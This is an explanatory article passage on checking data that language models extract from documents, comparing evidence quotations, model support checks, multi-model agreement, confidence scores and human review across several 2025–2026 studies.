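If the model has to supply an evidence span with each value, software can search the source for the span instead of the value. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records of vibration tests on a satellite's folded solar panels. Two models filled in 76 fields from five versions of the same Chinese test records.

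One field was the abort limit, the vibration level at which the equipment stops the test. The records didn't give a number for it. They did give a response limit of 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity), which engineers use to decide where to reduce the shaking. One of the models, Qwen-plus, entered 65 g as the abort limit and quoted the sentence about the response limit. The value then went through three tests:

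| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The quotation occurs in the records | pass |
| The quotation contains the same number and unit | pass |
| The quotation contains wording about aborting a test | fail, so the software sets the field to null |

Only the last test examines whether the quotation supports the value. It uses a keyword rule that someone has to write for each field. Wu and colleagues finished writing theirs after seeing the models' errors, so the rules would probably do less well on new documents. The measurement files show abort limits of 81.83 g and 129.69 g, so the 65 g reading was wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it was plausible, since the records mention emergency stops at points with a response limit.

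*ReviewPilot*, released in October 2026, applies only the first test. It marks a field "verified" if at least one quoted passage occurs in the source paper and "unverified" otherwise, but keeps the value either way. It requires a quotation only when it works from an abstract or a web page because it couldn't obtain the paper. It would mark the 65 g abort limit as verified. The paper describing the system warns that finding a passage doesn't establish that it supports the value.

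On 178 papers about epidemics, *ReviewPilot* returned both a fully correct value and a quotation that software could find for 70–71% of the fields with a value in the answer key. The rate was 53–56% for a single prompt to the same models and 41–45% for an earlier system, AgentSLR. *ReviewPilot*'s F1 scores for the values alone were less than 2 points higher than the single prompt's, so most of its advantage over the single prompt probably comes from returning quotations that can be found. The 70–71% excludes fields with no value in the key, so it doesn't show how often the "verified" label appears beside an unsupported value. When researchers compared the output for eight biomedical papers with the sources, they corrected three values by removing labels that the papers didn't support.

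### What a quotation rule costs

Wu and colleagues ran each model with and without a request for quotations, a rare test of whether the request itself changes the extracted values. Qwen-plus entered the 65 g abort limit for all five versions of the records without the request, but for only two with it. The model may have left the field empty when it found nothing to quote.

Asking for quoted evidence also caused a new kind of error. One version of the records gave accelerations in metres per second squared, which Qwen-plus had previously converted to g. With the quotation request, it copied four of the numbers without converting them and labelled them g, making them nearly ten times too large. Checking the units against the quotations caught these errors.

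After all three checks, every remaining value was correct in nine of the ten outputs. But the checks had removed 53 correct values and only 8 wrong ones, so by a simple count of errors they made the outputs worse. They would be worthwhile only if a wrong value did at least seven times as much damage as a missing one, which is possible when the values control a test on expensive hardware.

For many correct values, the models had shortened the quotation or quoted only part of the evidence. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem with two repairs. The software now accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if every fragment occurs in the source in the right order. If a quotation still fails, the software queries the model again about that field alone, using only the part of the records the value came from. On versions of the records not used to design the repairs, the strictest policy stopped four correct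 outputs before the repairs and one after them.

A passage that a model labels as evidence may not be a quotation. In *VERDICT*, 49.8% of 653 evidence passages closely matched the wording of the article, and 17.6% had no matching sequence of words. *VERDICT* releases these passages as an aid to finding the right paper, not as traceable data.

Quotations also can't reveal what a model left out. When Wu and colleagues deleted one of the three directions of shaking from an output, the quotation still matched the records and the other two directions were correct.

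### Asking a model whether the quotation supports the value

A support check replaces the keyword rules with a model that judges whether the quotation supports the value. *Ghost Entities*, by the company Scidonia, reports on such a check. Three models extracted entities, events and relations (links between two entities, such as a researcher and a paper) from eight documents and had to cite a phrase for every item.

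Before the check, 11.5% of GPT-5.4's relations had no support in the phrase it cited, compared with 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. After the second pass, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.2%.

Most of the unsupported items that Scidonia looked up were true. Many came from a Wikipedia article about language models, from which GPT-5.4 extracted 231 relations, 169 of them (73.2%) unsupported. The model had linked papers to their authors, for example Tom B. Brown to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, but the phrases it cited contained only the titles.

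Scidonia doesn't say how many correct items the second-pass check removed, but the company's own figures suggest that it removed some. Exact matches made up 91.4% of the 793 names of people that Gemini extracted, and 88.7% after the check. Removing only bad items would have raised that share, so either the check removed at least 22 exact matches or the judge scored some of the same names differently the second time. Removing correct items lowers recall, although a companion article, Scidonia's *Which LLM Finds People Best?*, describes the check as designed to raise precision without reducing recall, since it adds no new items.

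Some rejected items had a correct value but the wrong quotation. Claude extracted "South Park" from the Wikipedia article, which does mention the series, but cited a phrase about something else. Deleting the item loses a value that the document supports. Asking the model for a better quotation, as Wu and colleagues did, might save the value.

Another limitation of the 0.2% figure is that it mostly shows agreement between two model judgements, because the check and the scoring were nearly the same test. In the second pass, a model judged whether the cited phrase supported the item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the surviving items by reading the same cited phrases, and Scidonia had no human answers to compare with.

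Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, had human answers for the notes of 1,166 patients with suspected strokes at a Korean hospital. They used Llama 3 8B with extra training on similar notes. For each extracted value, software found the three most similar passages in the note, and the model then confirmed or corrected the value. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 86.0%. Because software chose the passages, the check didn't depend on the model quoting the right one. The study doesn't report how many correct values the model changed to wrong ones, or how much of the gain came from correcting unsupported values rather than misread ones.

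Asking a model more generally to reconsider its work may help less than asking this kind of narrow question. Oami and colleagues found that a self-reflection prompt raised the accuracy of background details by only 1.1 to 3.4 points for three models from 2024. But they counted every kind of error, so their result isn't directly comparable with Scidonia's.

A checker can also make a record worse. Wu and colleagues had their two models review each other's output on four versions of the records. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found five of Qwen-plus's seven errors and flagged no correct fields. Qwen-plus found neither of DeepSeek's two errors and flagged 13 correct fields. For three of the four versions, it proposed changing DeepSeek's empty abort limit to 65 g. Accepting these corrections would have replaced a correct null with an unsupported value.

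### When models agree on a value the text doesn't give

Another check is to run the extraction several times, or with several models, and keep the values that agree. Repeating it with the same model is a poor test of whether the source supports a value, because the model can return the same unsupported value every time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the extraction, Qwen-plus changed only two fields, neither of them the abort limit, so it must have entered 65 g every time. DeepSeek returned identical values for all 76 fields, including its two errors.

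A different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose one model fills a share *f* of the blank fields. When it fills one, a second model also fills it with probability *r*, and if both fill it, they give the same value with probability *m*. The share of blank fields that ends up with an agreed but unsupported value is then

*f* × *r* × *m*.

If each model fills 10% of blank fields independently of the other, *r* is also 10%, and they agree on an unsupported value in at most 1% of blank fields. But if both models tend to fill the same blank fields, with *r* at 80% and *m* at 90%, they agree on an unsupported value in 7.2% of blank fields. Requiring agreement would then remove only 28% of the first model's unsupported values.

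The value of *m* depends on where the unsupported value comes from. Two models that invent a collector's number will hardly ever both produce 1042, but they may well both supply the family Myrtaceae from stored knowledge they share. The same can happen with answer keys built from model agreement.

In tests outside extraction, models often made the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more when both were wrong, so better models may give less independent confirmation.

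Choosing models from different companies may help, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group of models answers correctly, while a group with higher average accuracy fails because nearly all its GPT models make the same error. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed.

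The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes an older extraction test of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. When the two models agreed, their answers were 94% accurate, so about one in 17 was still wrong. The hallucination rate fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

Requiring the two models to agree did better in the satellite study, where it caught both omissions that quotations had missed. Wu and colleagues planted 16 errors in fields that the later analysis used, and the agreement check stopped all 16. However, they planted the errors in one model's output after extraction, so the test doesn't show whether agreement catches mistakes that both models make.

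### Letting models see each other's answers

In some systems, models revise their answers after reading each other's. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction* (Schneider, Maitra and colleagues, 2026), presented to the American Society for Engineering Education, describes a small test of this. Three models extracted details from a single machine-learning paper, such as the inputs, the number of data points and the accuracy of each method. Each model then received the other two models' answers and could update its own.

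The study scored correctness, completeness and compliance (whether the model followed the instructions and added nothing extra) from 0 to 1. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model | Correctness | Completeness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Auto | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.60 → 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.67 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

Gemini's output became more factually accurate, but it followed the instructions less closely and covered less of the paper. The results for Claude 4.5 Sonnet are unclear because its final completeness is 0.93 in the results section but 1.00 in the conclusion. The conclusion also states that correctness improved for every model, but in the results section Claude's fell from 1.00 to 0.93.

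The study used only one paper, so a single changed answer could account for some of these differences. It also doesn't separately score fields that the paper leaves blank. Agreement between models is weaker evidence once they have read each other's answers, because one may have copied another. A project that uses agreement as a check should record it before the models exchange anything.

### Confidence scores

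A confidence score estimates how likely a value is to be right, so that people can check the doubtful ones first. The method that needs the least computation uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, point out that these probabilities can be high even when the model has no basis for its answer, and that a correct free-text answer can have a low probability because the model could have worded it in many ways. When they ran their tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't provide these probabilities.

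Goh and Mueller's company, Cleanlab, sells a tool that gives each record and each field a trust score. Using the outputs of five models and the company's own four datasets, they compared the tool with average token probabilities and with a model acting as judge. They report that the trust scores detected errors with 25% better precision and recall than the alternatives. The judge worked better when it scored each field in a separate call than when it scored all the fields in one call, but separate calls cost more, and some customers with more than 50 fields ran into usage limits.

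This is a vendor's test of its own product. The judge and the trust scores both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and a stronger judge might have done better. Goh and Mueller don't report results for blank fields. In their example, an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024 becomes a record with an amount of 1530.50 and a date of 31 February. The tool scores these fields 0.16 and 0.03, and scores the correct vendor name 0.99. But a string match would have caught the wrong amount, and a simple rule would have rejected the impossible date.

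A model's confidence is less useful for detecting an unsupported value when the value is true, as with the family Myrtaceae. In *CLADE*, when a page named only a species' genus or family, the models' confidence was barely better than chance even at separating right guesses from wrong ones.

### Why a database can't replace the source

A database lookup can confirm that a species, a person or a court ruling exists, but not that the source text mentions it, because the lookup doesn't use the text. Tom B. Brown, for example, will be in a database of researchers no matter which phrase the model cited. Keck and colleagues' entity linking has the same limit.

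A lookup is most useful alongside a search of the source. The legal pipeline uses both for principles, which must appear in the judgment and on the experts' list. It could also use both for court rulings. The two false citations that passed its filter combined a number and year from the judgment with the wrong authority. If no ruling with those details exists, checking a database of rulings would reveal the error that the text search missed.

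Some lookups use records of the same event instead of a general reference work. Wu and colleagues compared the extracted values with files the measuring equipment saved during the vibration tests. Qwen-plus's value of 65 g for the abort limit doesn't match those files. But if the model had returned 81.83 g, the comparison could have confirmed a number that appears nowhere in the written records. A project that wants the true limit should take it from the files and cite them, not the text, as the source.

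### Choosing which records people should review

Human review takes the most time, so projects usually limit it to records that look doubtful. Kim and colleagues estimate that extracting comparable data by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per patient, compared with 8.3 seconds for their pipeline. They used two flags to choose records for review.

The similarity flag converts each complete record into a list of numbers that represents its content, compares it with 200 records that people had validated, and marks the record if it is unusually different from them. The fallback flag comes from the support check, and sends a record to a person if the software can't find a passage in the note that is similar enough to an extracted value. Two doctors reviewed every flagged record and a random sample of the others.

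| Records reviewed | Number | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by similarity | 93 | 58 (62.4%) |
| Flagged by the fallback | 14 | 11 (78.6%) |
| Not flagged | 182 | 7 (3.8%) |

The flags clearly helped the doctors find records with errors. But if 3.8% of the 1,059 unflagged records had errors, that is about 41 more, and the flags caught 69 of roughly 110 records with errors, or 63%. Because the doctors found only seven errors in the random sample, the true share could be from about 45% to 78%. A project that reviewed only flagged records would have missed the rest and, without the random sample, could not have estimated how many there were.

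The similarity flag can miss values invented for blank fields, because it detects unusual records and an invented value can make a record look more normal. In this hospital, 57.4% of the patients had high blood pressure, so a record that wrongly included it would resemble many validated ones.

Kim and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 86.0% to 97.0% after the review. The doctors found errors in 76 records, 6.5% of the total, so correcting them could have added at most 6.5 of those 11 points. The team also used the corrections to train the model further, which may account for the rest, but the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

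The doctors attributed 9% of the errors to true hallucinations, meaning values with no support in the note, and another 18% to ambiguous abbreviations such as "CA", which could mean cancer or cardiac arrest. A record that lists cancer when the note meant cardiac arrest also contains an unsupported value, so the 9% understates the share of errors that were unsupported values.

People make mistakes in extraction too. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a re-examination of 201 systematic reviews of side effects, which found at least one extraction error in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews. A review contains many values, so the error rate per value would be much lower. In the stroke study, two doctors checked each record independently and a senior colleague helped settle their disagreements. This makes the corrections more reliable but costs more.
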